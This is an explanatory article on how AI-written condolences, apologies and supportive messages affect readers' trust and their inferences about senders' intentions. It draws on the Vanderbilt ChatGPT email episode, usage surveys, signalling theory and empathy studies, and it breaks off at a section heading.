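# How AI-written empathy changes trust and how we infer others' intentions

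## What do a message's kind words tell its reader about the sender?

People read an apology, a thank-you note or a letter of condolence partly to learn whether the sender understands what happened, feels sorry or grateful, and will behave well afterwards. Until recently, somebody had to write such a message or at least pick out a card. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text, can now write one on request in seconds. Psychologists, economists and communication researchers have therefore begun to study whether readers still trust kind words and whether they should.

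### The Peabody email

An early public dispute over AI-written empathy took place at Vanderbilt University. On February 16, 2023, the equity, diversity and inclusion office of Peabody College, Vanderbilt's school of education, emailed its community about a shooting at Michigan State University that had killed three students and injured five others. Two deans, Nicole Joseph and Hasina Mohyuddin, signed the email along with a graduate assistant. A note at the bottom credited ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier.

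The email urged readers to honor the victims and build a safe and inclusive environment through respect and understanding. According to The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023), it mentioned Peabody once and contained nothing else specific to Vanderbilt. It also referred to "recent Michigan shootings" when there had been only one. It didn't list any university service that a distressed student could contact, according to The Week's *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to pen 'disgusting' email*.

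Students objected for different reasons. Jackson Davis, a senior, thought the email resembled the bland statements that university administrations release after morally significant events. Samuel Lu, a sophomore, found it hard to take a message seriously when the sender had not taken the time to express genuine thoughts and feelings. Bethanie Stauffer, a recent graduate, saw "a sick and twisted irony" in making a computer write about togetherness. Joseph Sexton, another senior, wondered whether the administration would do the same after a student or staff member died. Laith Kayat, whose younger sister attended Michigan State, wanted the university's leaders to act against gun violence. At least one commenter on the newspaper's site disagreed, arguing that it was a leap to assume the signatories did not care just because they had used ChatGPT as a starting point.

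Joseph apologized the next evening. She stood by the email's message of inclusivity but wrote that using ChatGPT to speak for a community in a time of sorrow contradicted the college's values. On February 18, Camilla Benbow, the dean of Peabody, announced a review, and both deans stepped back. Benbow was "deeply troubled" that the email had missed the need for personal connection and empathy (The Vanderbilt Hustler, 2023), and she told CBS News that it had bypassed the college's usual layers of review. The two deans returned on April 11. In another interview that month, Lu told The Vanderbilt Hustler (2023) that the email was a careless mistake and that a longer suspension would serve no purpose.

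The episode is weak evidence of how AI authorship itself affects readers. The email was vague and got a basic fact wrong, so some students would probably have disliked it whoever wrote it, and it came from an office rather than a friend. Students also knew about ChatGPT only because the deans had told them. The Hustler ran the email through OpenAI's newly launched detection tool, which rated it as likely AI-generated, but OpenAI warned that the tool gave that rating to only 26% of AI-written text. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers have to keep the words the same and vary what readers believe about who wrote them.

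### Words, feelings and later conduct

Even so, the students' complaints separate three judgements that a reader may make. Davis was judging the quality of the words, Lu and Stauffer were judging whether there was feeling behind them, and Sexton and Kayat were concerned with what the sender would do later. A sender can do well on one of these and badly on another. A friend may write a clumsy note, for example, and then bring dinner every night for a week. An LLM can improve the words without changing the sender's feelings or later conduct.

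Readers of a kind message may care most about how the sender will act later. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), a short theoretical article, proposes that genuine empathy changes how close people expect a relationship to be and how committed they expect the other person to remain. On this account, people devalue empathic replies they believe AI has edited because those replies are a poorer guide to the relationship's future.

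*Universal dimensions of social cognition*, by Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, reviews evidence that people judge one another mainly on warmth and competence. Warmth concerns perceived intent and covers traits such as friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity and trustworthiness. Competence concerns perceived ability, including intelligence, skill and creativity. In one line of research the paper describes, the two dimensions accounted for 82% of the variance in how people perceived everyday social behavior. People also tend to judge warmth first and give it more weight, which makes sense if a stranger's intentions matter more to one's safety than the stranger's ability to carry them out. A well-written condolence letter may suggest that the sender is competent, but its recipient mostly wants to know about the sender's warmth.

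Kind words were never especially strong evidence about a sender's character. Fiske and colleagues report that people see warm behavior as controllable and socially expected, and so as not very diagnostic, meaning that it does little to distinguish one kind of person from another. Even unkind people can be nice when it suits them. Cold or deceitful behavior is more diagnostic because observers can't attribute it to good manners. People expect a university's condolence email to be kind, so the Peabody deans' phrases would have earned them little credit even if they had written every word. But students may have seen the note about ChatGPT as a lapse, and lapses count heavily, which would explain why a single line at the bottom outweighed everything above it. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) tests a related idea directly by measuring how much an AI label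 changes what readers infer from an apology.

Benbow's own complaint was about empathy, a term that psychologists use for several different things. "Empathy is not hard to define; it's too easy," the psychologist Mark Davis remarks in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, adding that everybody has a definition and nobody agrees. Davis and several coauthors want researchers to name the components instead. Three of them matter here:

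- Cognitive empathy is understanding what someone feels. Davis and colleagues call it perspective taking.
- Emotional empathy is sharing the feeling, or "vicarious affect."
- Motivational empathy is wanting to help, which they class as sympathy or compassion.

Of these, cognitive empathy is the easiest to display in writing. A letter that describes exactly what a widow misses about her husband is good evidence that its writer understood her loss. The reader has to infer the sharing of grief and the wish to help, since anyone can assert them. If an LLM wrote the letter, even the evidence of understanding becomes ambiguous, because the apt phrase may owe nothing to the sender. (A private detail is different. The sender still had to know it and think it worth including.)

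LLMs can write comforting messages without any experience of grief. They learn from billions of words that people have written, including many of comfort and advice. When someone mentions a breakup or a frightening diagnosis, the models predict statistically what a supportive reply looks like. Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, calls the result "a synthesis of human empathy" and compares it to the average of a crowd's guesses, in which individual errors cancel out. If that is right, the kindness in an AI-written note came from people, but not necessarily from the person who signed it.

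### Who is behind the words

What a reader can infer also depends on who or what is offering the comfort. Research on AI-written empathy covers three situations, and findings from one do not necessarily apply to the others.

**A person sends words that AI wrote.** This is AI-mediated communication, which Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020) defines as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on someone's behalf. The definition covers spelling correction and Gmail's suggested replies as well as whole letters. The paper distinguishes cases by, among other things, how much the AI changes and how closely the sender supervises it. The Peabody email is toward the high end of the first scale. In this kind of communication, the reader wants to know the intentions of a human sender whose message has passed through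 an AI.

**An AI system comforts the reader in its own voice.** Hancock and colleagues exclude assistants such as Siri and Alexa from their definition because they do not represent another person. When the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support, and a smaller share for companionship. In these cases no friend has delegated the task of caring, though a comforted reader may still wonder what the chatbot's words reveal about the system or the company that built it.

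**The reader does not know whether the sender used AI.** The Peabody deans were unusual in crediting ChatGPT. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, point out that senders who expect disapproval have a reason to hide their use of AI, and that readers are poor at detecting it. Even so, a reader's suspicion can be enough to do damage. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), some participants came to believe, without prompting, that AI had helped with replies the researchers had presented as human. That belief lowered the empathy and support they perceived.

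### How common the practice is

The artist Olivia Tai sets up a box in public places and invites passers-by to confess their AI secrets, a project the Associated Press described in November 2026. The confessions, reprinted in ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), included a breakup text, a letter for the 80th birthday of a girlfriend's grandmother, and every text one person had sent to a boyfriend. The same story quotes Danielle Hass, who studies consumer behavior at Kennesaw State University and has run experiments on how people feel about using AI for personal messages. "Everyone felt guilty," Hass said, including people who had used AI before, because they felt dishonest. Senders would have little reason to feel that way unless they expected readers to assume the words were the sender's own.

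Dating is another common setting. An earlier Associated Press story, in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Chatbots Hit The Dating Scene, Becoming The Lovelorn’s Modern-day Cyrano* (2026), found that people who use AI to look for romance most often use chatbots to draft messages to potential matches and to interpret the messages they receive. Presumably, both people are using AI in some of these exchanges.

Anecdotes like these show the range of the practice, but not how common it is. The most direct evidence of that comes from YouGov, which asked a nationally representative sample of 2,442 US adults in February 2026 about the AI features built into messaging apps. In the previous month, 13% had used them to draft a message from scratch and 13% to rewrite or edit one, while 67% had not used any such feature. Drafting from scratch was somewhat more common among younger adults, at 17% of millennials and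 16% of Gen Z. These figures probably understate how many people use AI to write messages, because the question did not cover people who copy text from a separate chatbot.

Two broader polls suggest that the practice is growing. In April 2026, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found that 20% of US adult citizens had used AI to write an email to someone, while 52% had not and would not consider it. The share who never used AI to help them write fell from 60% in August 2025 to 54% in April 2026. Among those who did use it, the share who sent entire AI-written documents or messages unedited rose from 8% to 14%, or roughly 6% of all adults in the later poll. The margin of error is about four points for each poll and larger for the subgroup who write with AI, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

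Other surveys give much higher numbers. Verasight's *At home, people mostly use AI for writing and recommendations* (2025) reports that 45% of US adults use AI to write or edit personal messages, emails or social media posts, but the question covered editing as well as writing, and public posts as well as private messages. Verasight's panel may also lean toward AI users, since only 10% of its respondents said they did not use AI in their personal lives, whereas 31% of YouGov's April sample never used AI tools. Of Zhu and Molnar's 647 participants, 46% had used AI to write messages in the preceding two weeks, but they take online studies for pay and are not a representative sample. In Britain, one in eight people have used AI to write their Christmas cards, according to TechRadar's *AI is even writing our Christmas cards now*.

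The American figures suggest that between one adult in eight and one in five has had AI draft a message to another person, and that many more have used it to edit. None of the American surveys separates condolences and apologies from notes about a delivery. The share of messages that AI writes is much smaller than the share of people who have ever used it to write one, because 74% of Americans text every day, and someone who asks AI for one difficult text in a month will have written dozens of others unaided. However, the difficult texts are the ones that readers study for signs of care.

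Hancock and colleagues saw two ways readers might respond as they learned about such tools. Readers could stop relying on wording and style to judge the sender, because they would know that a machine might have supplied them. Or they could keep holding the sender responsible for every word, much as they blame a misspelling on the writer and not on the spellchecker. Scott Claessens, a University of Bristol researcher interviewed by the Associated Press, thinks people want effort from their relationships because it shows that the other person is invested. Signalling theory, which economists developed to explain when a message is credible, similarly links a message's credibility to what the sender gives up to send it. An LLM makes a thoughtful note easier to write for people who care and for people who don't, so it is unclear whether the words still count as evidence of intent.

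## When is a kind message evidence of good intentions?

A kind message is evidence that its sender cares if people who care are more likely to send it than people who don't. If both are equally likely to send it, the recipient learns nothing from it about the sender's feelings, however moving it is. Signalling theory explains why one kind of sender might be more likely than another to send a message or do anything else observable. Its classic examples are job applicants and peacocks, and researchers have since applied it to apologies and AI.

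In *Undermining Mental Proof*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) define a "mental proof" as an observable action that certifies something unobservable about a person's mind, such as a value or an intention. They argue that LLMs can undermine these proofs by making it easier to decide what to say. How much an LLM weakens a particular proof depends on what made the action convincing.

### Why education can be a signal

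Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who sees only an applicant's observable characteristics and cannot tell in advance how productive the applicant will be. Applicants can't alter some of these characteristics, such as age. Spence called the ones they can alter, such as education, "signals", and he counted time and mental strain among the costs of altering them. He added that people who get an education need not think of themselves as signalling, and the same is presumably true of most people who write to a grieving friend.

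In his numerical example, each worker in the first group is worth 1 to the employer, and each worker in the second is worth 2. Getting *y* units of education costs a worker in the first group *y* and a worker in the second *y*/2, and it doesn't make either more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *t* units of education and 1 to everyone else, so workers get either exactly *t* units or none.

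- A less productive worker ends up with 1 without education and 2 − *t* with it, and so skips it if *t* is more than 1.
- A more productive worker ends up with 1 without education and 2 − *t*/2 with it, and so gets it if *t* is less than 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. If the threshold is 1.5, a less productive worker who got the education would end up with 0.5 instead of 1, while a more productive worker who gets it ends up with 1.25. The employer then finds that the educated workers are worth 2 and has no reason to change the pay rule. Spence called this a signalling equilibrium.

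The two groups choose differently because education costs them different amounts. A higher threshold makes education more expensive for those who get it, but the employer learns no more from a threshold of 1.9 than from one of 1.1. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice at every threshold, and the employer could never learn anything useful from it. Everyone might still get educated, because the employer would assume that anyone who didn't was less productive. Spence pointed out that a job can keep an entry requirement indefinitely even though the requirement conveys no information.

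Before LLMs, a person who had been thinking about a bereaved friend probably found it easier to write a good letter than a person who had not, because the first person already had something to say. If an LLM makes the letter equally easy for both, a good letter no longer helps the friend tell who had been thinking about them. People may still feel obliged to send one, since a friend who sends nothing, or only a line, will look worse than before.

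### Does an honest signal have to be costly?

Biologists have a similar problem with peacocks, whose trains attract females but may also reduce the males' chance of survival. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that males benefit from such displays because surviving with such a handicap shows that they are of high quality. According to Penn and Számadó's *The Handicap Principle* (2019), Zahavi extended the idea to every kind of signal and later wrote that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". The idea was controversial until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to vindicate it.

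In Grafen's main example, a male's fitness is *p*^*r* × *q*^*a*, where *p* is what the female gives in response to his display, *r* is a constant, *q* is his quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and *a* is how much he advertises. His chance of survival is *q*^*a*. If two hypothetical males with qualities of 0.9 and 0.5 each raise their advertising from 1 to 2, the stronger male's chance of survival falls by a tenth, from 90% to 81%, while the weaker male's falls by half, from 50% to 25%.

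Penn and Számadó think that Grafen and most of his readers drew the wrong conclusion from this. In the model, each male advertises at the level that is best for him, and nobody wastes anything. A weak male who imitated a strong one would lose more in survival than he gained in mating, so he doesn't do it. Signals can therefore stay honest without a large sacrifice from honest senders, as long as cheating would leave the cheater worse off. In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) go further and argue that biologists should drop the phrase "costly signalling" and speak of trade-offs. They cite models in which signals stay honest because honest senders gain more from sending them, and others in which honest senders lose nothing by signalling. They expect senders who all face the same trade-off to send the same signal, which leaves the receiver unable to tell them apart.

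A laboratory experiment with people gives some support for this. In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) varied both the cost of sending an honest signal and whether different types of sender faced different trade-offs. The trade-offs influenced honesty much more than the cost did. When they differed, honesty remained very high even if senders profited from producing the signal. Számadó helped develop the theory as well as run the experiment, and a decision game in a laboratory is very different from writing a condolence letter. But the result fits Spence's arithmetic, which requires costs to differ between senders, not merely to be high. In *When trusted signals collapse*, the psychologist Tom Stafford states the rule shared by economists and biologists in a form that covers most cases: a signal has to cost fakers more than it costs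 the honest. He applies it to job applications.

The objection to Zahavi is correct, but AI-written notes are still weaker evidence of good intentions. A letter to an old friend is good evidence of affection, even if the writer enjoyed writing it, when someone without that affection would have found it a chore. An LLM removes the chore, so writing becomes about equally attractive to both people. This would weaken the evidence even if neither of them had ever found writing a burden.

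### How much should a reader's belief change?

Recipients seldom know how much effort a sender put into a message. They have only a rough idea of which kinds of people write which kinds of messages, and Bayes' rule describes how that idea should affect their beliefs. Suppose that before reading a colleague's note, a bereaved woman thinks there is a 60% chance that the colleague cares about her loss. Suppose also that 80% of caring colleagues and 20% of uncaring ones write thoughtful notes, and that the rest send perfunctory ones.

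Out of 100 such colleagues, 60 care, and 48 of those write thoughtful notes. Of the 40 who don't care, 8 write thoughtful notes. So 48 of the 56 thoughtful notes come from people who care, and after reading one she should be 86% confident that the writer cares. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. A caring colleague is four times as likely as an uncaring one to write a thoughtful note (80% divided by 20%). Before she read the note, the odds that the colleague cares were 60 to 40. Multiplying them by 4 gives 6 to 1, which is 86%.

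An LLM's effect on these numbers depends on who uses it. If both caring and uncaring people use it, 90% of caring people and 70% of uncaring people might send thoughtful notes. If only caring people who struggle with words use it, the figures might be 95% and 20%. All of these percentages are invented to illustrate the rule that connects them.

| Who uses AI | Caring senders who write thoughtfully | Uncaring senders who write thoughtfully | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a thoughtful note | Belief after a perfunctory note |
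|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| Both kinds of sender | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Only caring people who struggle with words | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 0.88 | 0.09 |

AI can weaken or strengthen a thoughtful note as evidence of good intentions, depending on who uses it. If caring and uncaring senders both use AI, the note barely changes the reader's initial estimate of 0.6. If only inarticulate caring people use it, the note is slightly better evidence than it was before LLMs existed.

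However, the two effects are very unequal in size. If every caring person wrote thoughtfully and uncaring people didn't change, the likelihood ratio would rise only from 4 to 5. The ratio is much more sensitive to changes among uncaring senders, because so few of them wrote thoughtful notes to begin with. Suppose AI helps three-quarters of the caring people who used to write badly to write well, raising the share of caring people who write thoughtfully to 95%. A thoughtful note would still be weaker evidence than before if the share of uncaring people who write one rose above 23.75%. That would happen if one in twenty of the uncaring people who used to send something perfunctory sent a thoughtful note written with an LLM instead.

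The last column of the table shows that people who write without help can be worse off, a milder form of the problem with Spence's empty job requirement. When only caring people use AI, a reader who gets a perfunctory note puts the chance that its writer cares at only 0.09. A caring colleague who writes badly and doesn't use an LLM, perhaps because it would feel dishonest, is then more likely to seem cold.

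It is hard to know which row is closest to reality, because the surveys of AI use don't ask people whether they cared about the person they were writing to. Effort deters uncaring people, who see little reason to spend an hour on a letter, but also caring people who find writing difficult, so a tool that removes it should attract both. But even an AI-written note requires somebody to remember the funeral and decide to write. Many uncaring people won't do that, so receiving a note may still be some evidence that the sender cares, even when its wording no longer tells the recipient much.

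The calculation also assumes that the reader knows how common AI use is. A reader who has never heard of LLMs would still be 86% confident when only 66% was justified. A reader who suspects that every message is AI-written would give too little credit to a colleague who spent the evening writing a letter.

### Costly apologies

Apologies are a good test of the theory because the offender has just given the victim a reason for doubt, and saying "I'm sorry" is easy. Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, modelled an offender who has gained at a victim's expense. A sincere offender wants the relationship to continue, while an exploitative one wants forgiveness only to take advantage of the victim again.

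Let *b*<sub>e</sub> be the gain from one act of exploitation and *b*<sub>c</sub> the smaller gain from one round of cooperation. If the two people go on to another round with probability *w* each time, they can expect *w*/(1 − *w*) future rounds. An exploitative offender won't pay more than *b*<sub>e</sub> for forgiveness, while a sincere one will pay up to the value of all the future cooperation. An apology that costs *a* therefore separates them if

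*b*<sub>e</sub> < *a* < *b*<sub>c</sub> × *w*/(1 − *w*).

For example, suppose exploitation is worth 2, a round of cooperation is worth 1, and *w* is 0.8. The pair can then expect four more rounds, and any apology that requires the offender to give up between 2 and 4 will separate sincere offenders from exploitative ones. If *w* is only 0.6, they can expect 1.5 more rounds, and no apology can separate the two, because a sacrifice large enough to deter exploiters would be more than the relationship is worth to a sincere offender. Both kinds of offender give up the same amount to apologize in this model, but they gain different amounts from it, as in the biologists' models of differing benefits.

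If an apology mainly required the effort of writing it, an LLM can reduce that effort to the point where it no longer deters exploitative offenders, and they will start to send good apologies too. Sincere offenders would then need to make some other sacrifice to show they mean it.

Ohtsubo and Watanabe tested whether victims find an apology more sincere when it costs the apologizer something, using Japanese undergraduates. In the first experiment, 60 students imagined that a friend had borrowed their electronic dictionary and returned it a week late, after they had needed it for homework. Half read that the friend apologized, and half read that the friend also bought them lunch. The students who read about the lunch rated the apology as more sincere, by 0.88 standard deviations, but they may have been responding to the benefit of a free lunch rather than its cost to the friend.

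The second experiment removed that explanation by using costs that did not benefit the victim. Seventy-seven students read about friends who, for instance, cancelled a flight and bought a new ticket to apologize sooner, or who apologized when they next happened to meet. The costly apologies again seemed more sincere, this time by 1.04 standard deviations.

In the third experiment, 42 students were told that a partner in another room had divided 1,000 yen and left them only 200. The partner was fictitious. Every student then received the same handwritten message, "I am sorry but I had no choice." Half believed that the partner had paid the experimenter 500 yen to send it, and half believed that sending it was free. The students found the paid apology more sincere by 1.11 standard deviations. Given the chance to send a complaint, 7 of the 21 who had received the free apology did so, compared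 with 1 of the 21 who had received the paid one. That student added a comment doubting that the partner would really pay.

The third experiment has a flaw that makes it more relevant to AI. Paying 500 yen let a partner compose an apology, whereas the free option was to pick a ready-made message from a list and copy it out by hand. So students who received the free apology had reason to think their partner had neither paid for the words nor composed them, and we can't tell which mattered more. Somebody who copies out an LLM's apology is much like a partner who picked a message from the list.

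Two smaller follow-up studies help explain what victims were responding to. In one, participants imagined an offender who waited outside their workplace for an hour to apologize, and rated the apology's sincerity 4.67 out of 5. When the offender instead lost an hour at a station because of a train accident, the rating was 3.41, no better than the 3.83 for an offender who lost no time. The hour raised the rating only when the offender had chosen to spend it on the apology. In the other study, the partner had shortchanged two people, then paid to apologize to one and apologized to the other for free. Recipients rated the paid apology 4.56 and the free one 3.45. The partner's overall generosity was the same either way, so participants seem to have taken the payment as evidence of how the partner regarded them in particular. By that standard, an email to a whole college is poor evidence of concern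 for any one student.

These experiments show that recipients treat voluntary sacrifices as a sign of sincerity. They don't show that recipients are right to, because the friends were imaginary and the partner did not exist. Some evidence from senders suggests they are. *Checking Boxes for Making an Apology* reports a 2015 finding by Ohtsubo and Yagi that people said they were more willing to put up with inconveniences, such as cancelling an important meeting, to apologize to partners they valued more. This stated willingness depends on culture and circumstances and may differ from what people do.

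Seeming sincere is also different from earning forgiveness. Ohtsubo and Watanabe expect a victim to weigh the offender's apparent sincerity against the value of the relationship and the harm another betrayal would do. An apology that required little sacrifice can be enough when there is a lot to gain and little to lose. Ohtsubo and Higuchi, in *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*, did not replicate an earlier finding that apologizing for an accident with a greater sacrifice seems more sincere but wins no more forgiveness. The sacrifice was still more closely associated with perceived sincerity than with forgiveness. An AI-written apology might therefore end a quarrel even if the victim doubts that it was heartfelt.

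### What can keep cheap words honest?

Ho (2012), in *Apologies as Signals*, developed an economic theory that covers a wider range of apologies. It predicts that people apologize more often in long relationships, early in relationships, and when the partners are better matched. Using similar reasoning in a VoxEU article, he argued that an apology with flowers works better the more the flowers cost. "I'm sorry – it wasn't my fault" is perhaps the least effective apology because it is the easiest to say, unless the speaker can offer proof that is hard to fake.

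But in Ho's theory, a free apology can also be honest. According to Ohtsubo and Watanabe, who discuss an earlier version of his work, this can happen when a false apology has other bad consequences for the person apologizing, such as punishment. In Ho's experiment, free apologies had a positive effect, and how much an apology cost made no significant difference. This conflicts with the simple view that more expensive apologies earn more trust. Ohtsubo and Watanabe suggest that players in repeated games forgive when doing so benefits them, whatever they think of the apology.

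Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. In it, a sender knows something that a receiver needs to know before acting, and the sender may prefer a different action from the one best for the receiver. If the two want the same thing, the receiver can rely on the sender's words. A driver, for example, has no reason to doubt a passenger who shouts that a truck is coming, since both want to avoid it. The more their interests differ, the vaguer the information the sender can credibly convey, until the sender can credibly convey none.

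People can rely on most of what relatives and close friends tell them, probably because they share interests. Shared interests are less helpful for judging an apology or an expression of sympathy, because the recipient is often trying to find out whether the sender shares her interests and so can't assume it. An AI-written note from a sister may therefore do no harm, while the same note from a new acquaintance gives the recipient little evidence of the sender's intentions.

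Reputation can also keep people honest when their words take little effort. Spence wrote about job applicants who enter the market too rarely to have a reason to build a reputation for accuracy, and he noted that signalling costs take the place of reputation in such a market. Friends and colleagues do have a reason, because they deal with one another for years. Ohtsubo and Watanabe describe a model by Silk, Kaldor and Boyd of female monkeys that grunt to show they are peaceful. The grunts take little effort, but each monkey believes another's grunts only until the first deception. A monkey therefore does better by being honest as long as future peaceful meetings are worth more than one successful attack. A person who sends a beautiful AI-written apology and then repeats the offense likewise loses the benefit of later apologies. The victim can later judge the sender by their behavior, but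 has to decide whether to trust them before seeing it.

A recipient can also hold senders to what they wrote. "I'll drive you to the hospital on Tuesday" is stronger evidence of good intentions than "I'm here for you", which commits the sender to very little. The specific promise is easy to check and embarrassing to break, so someone who doesn't mean it has a reason not to write it. That reason remains when an LLM drafts the promise, provided that the sender reads it and the recipient treats it as the sender's own. The LLM makes the promise easier to write, but the sender still has to keep it. Specific promises would be much weaker evidence if senders could excuse themselves by blaming the software.

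Threats of punishment may be less effective among friends. A victim who accepts an apology that required no sacrifice might warn the offender of consequences next time. Ohtsubo and Watanabe doubt that the offender would take this seriously, because the victim is declining to punish while making the threat. They accept that outside penalties generally help keep people honest.

People trust words that are easy to say more than these theories predict. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014) discuss economic experiments in which anonymous strangers with no reputation to protect break a partner's trust and often win it back with only promises and apologies. This may be because, as Ohtsubo and Watanabe suggest, human reactions to apologies evolved in small communities where almost every encounter was with someone one would meet again. People may therefore respond to a fluent AI-written apology from a stranger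 even when they have no good reason to.

### Scoring an AI system's empathy by its "cost"

All of this concerns human senders, who differ in how much they care and in what a message costs them. Juan, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Appropriateness of Empathy in AI*, apply signalling theory to chatbots that comfort users in their own voice. They want to avoid both gushing replies that seem manipulative and curt ones that seem dismissive. They propose to score each reply on three "signal cost proxies":

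- Emotional richness is the presence and strength of emotional or soothing language. "Ok, I understand" has a low cost, and "I'm really sorry, that must feel overwhelming" has a high one.
- Perspective-taking is how far the reply restates or validates the user's point of view. Wishing someone luck on an exam has a low cost, while saying that one can see why the exam makes them anxious has a high one.
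- Contextual tailoring is the use of details from the user's message. "That situation" has a low cost and "your mom's surgery" a high one.

These may be reasonable descriptions of a sympathetic reply, but they don't measure cost in the sense that signalling theory needs. A tired friend may have to make an effort to say more than "Ok, I understand." An LLM produces the longer sentence almost instantly and for almost no extra money. It also doesn't have to remember the surgery, because the user has just typed the word. Even if rich wording were costly, it would cost the same for a chatbot designed to help its users as for one designed to keep them talking, so by Spence's reasoning it could not distinguish the two. Juan and colleagues caution that perspective-taking in a chatbot is a feature of its language and not proof of understanding, and the same caution should apply to the word "cost."

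Their measure could still be useful for checking whether a reply fits the message it answers. They would score the user's message on the same three features to estimate how much empathy it calls for, and then combine the scores:

Appropriateness = 10 − |Demand − α × Supply|

The factor α is less than 1 because users rate chatbots as less empathetic than people even when the wording is comparable. Juan and colleagues do not give it a value, but if it were 0.8 and a user's demand were 8, a reply with a supply of 8 would score 8.4 and a reply with a supply of 10 would score 10. The formula would thus give a higher score to a chatbot that expressed more empathy than the user's message called for, to make up for the user's doubts about chatbots. If users have those doubts because chatbots produce warm words effortlessly, adding more warm words is an odd remedy, and it could bring back the gushing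 replies that the measure is supposed to prevent.

Another weakness is that the estimate of demand rises with emotional vocabulary, elaboration and detail, so a user who writes only "my mother died" could score lower than one who describes a bad day at length. Juan and colleagues presented the idea as a poster, without results. They plan to try it on WASSA 2023, a set of annotated conversations, and expect to find that chatbots make too little use of the details users give them.

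## Why do people rate machine-written comfort highly until they learn its source?

When an LLM and a person both reply to somebody's account of a bad week, readers usually find the LLM's reply more empathic. But they rate a reply lower when they believe AI wrote it than when they believe a person wrote the same words. Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) call these "two dueling effects" in their review of the research, *AI-Generated Empathy*. The team members agree on the results but disagree about what they mean. Anat Perry has argued that AI will never convey the essence of human empathy, while Michael Inzlicht has written in praise of empathic AI.

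In these experiments, an AI system seems to answer the reader in its own voice. Readers rate the AI replies lower once they learn the source, but often still no lower than the human ones.

### Ten tactics and a template

Readers who don't know the source judge a reply mostly by its words, so the words must explain the high ratings. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) examined what those words do by drawing up a list of ten "tactics" that a supportive writer can use within a phrase or a sentence. The examples below are invented replies to someone who has just lost a job.

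| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry." |
| Validation | "Anyone would be shaken by that." |
| Empowerment | "You're good at starting over." |
| Paraphrasing | "So they told you on a Friday, with no warning." |
| Reappraisal | "They cut the whole team, so it wasn't about your work." |
| Information | "Some companies will extend your health cover." |
| Advice | "Take the weekend off before you start applying." |
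| Self-disclosure | "I was laid off two years ago." |
| Assistance | "I can read your résumé tonight." |
| Questioning | "How did your husband take it?" |

In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, three LLMs (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5) wrote 303 replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support, and freelancers with a background in psychology wrote 290. Readers gave the LLMs average empathy ratings of 4.14 to 4.20 and the freelancers 3.71, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. This is in line with the 19 earlier comparisons the researchers cite, all of which favored AI, by 0.54 standard deviations on average.

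Length doesn't explain the gap. The freelancers wrote 234 words on average, as many as GPT-4 Turbo. Llama and Qwen averaged 147 and 166 words and still scored higher than the freelancers.

Annotators then marked which phrases used which tactic. All three LLMs paraphrased the post in at least 97% of their replies, validated the person's feelings in at least 90% and gave advice in at least 89%. The freelancers also paraphrased and advised in about 90% of their replies, but they used a wider range of tactics overall.

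The LLMs also used their tactics in much the same order. A typical reply may open with an expression of sorrow, paraphrase and validate what the user said, and then alternate advice and information tied to the user's situation with more reassurance. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's reply to someone whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm began with "I'm really sorry to hear that", restated the problem, and described feeling passionate about a game as understandable. It then gave six numbered suggestions, from time limits to therapy, and included the line "You're not alone in this" near the end.

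Gueorguieva and colleagues wrote this sequence as a formal pattern and checked how many replies fit it. Between 83% and 90% of the LLM replies did, and the pattern covered 85–92% of the text in those replies. Only 40% of the freelancers' replies fit. Because the researchers had built the pattern from these same replies, they tested it again on 2,962 replies by newer versions of the models to 1,000 other Reddit posts. It fit 60–83% of the new LLM replies and covered 81–91% of their text. It fit only 6.4% of the human comments they compared, which were the top-rated Reddit comment of at least 100 words under each post.

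They describe the template without showing that it causes the high ratings. To show that, someone would have to remove or reorder the tactics and ask readers to rate the replies again. The freelancers' results are suggestive, though. People with a background in psychology wrote in the LLMs' pattern much more often than Reddit users did, which is what one would expect if LLMs had picked up something like a counselor's manner. (Some of the freelancers may also have used an LLM, a possibility the researchers could not rule out.)

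*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) found a similar pattern in medicine by comparing ChatGPT's answers to 65 patients' questions with answers that physicians had posted on a Reddit forum. Coders who did not know who wrote each answer found more validation, reassurance and attentive listening in ChatGPT's. The largest difference was that the physicians seemed more hurried, by 1.82 standard deviations. ChatGPT's apparent bedside manner may come partly from not seeming rushed.

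LLM replies score well even though they mostly leave out the parts of a human reply that reveal most about the writer. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, the models asked questions in only 1% to 11% of their replies and offered to help in 0% to 11%. They never disclosed an experience of their own, whereas 17% of the freelancers and 68% of the Reddit commenters did. An LLM would be lying if it described being laid off, and it can't give practical help such as a ride to the hospital. But when a person offers to read a résumé tonight, they commit to doing something, and when they describe their own layoff, they expose themselves a little.

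### What an AI label does to the same words

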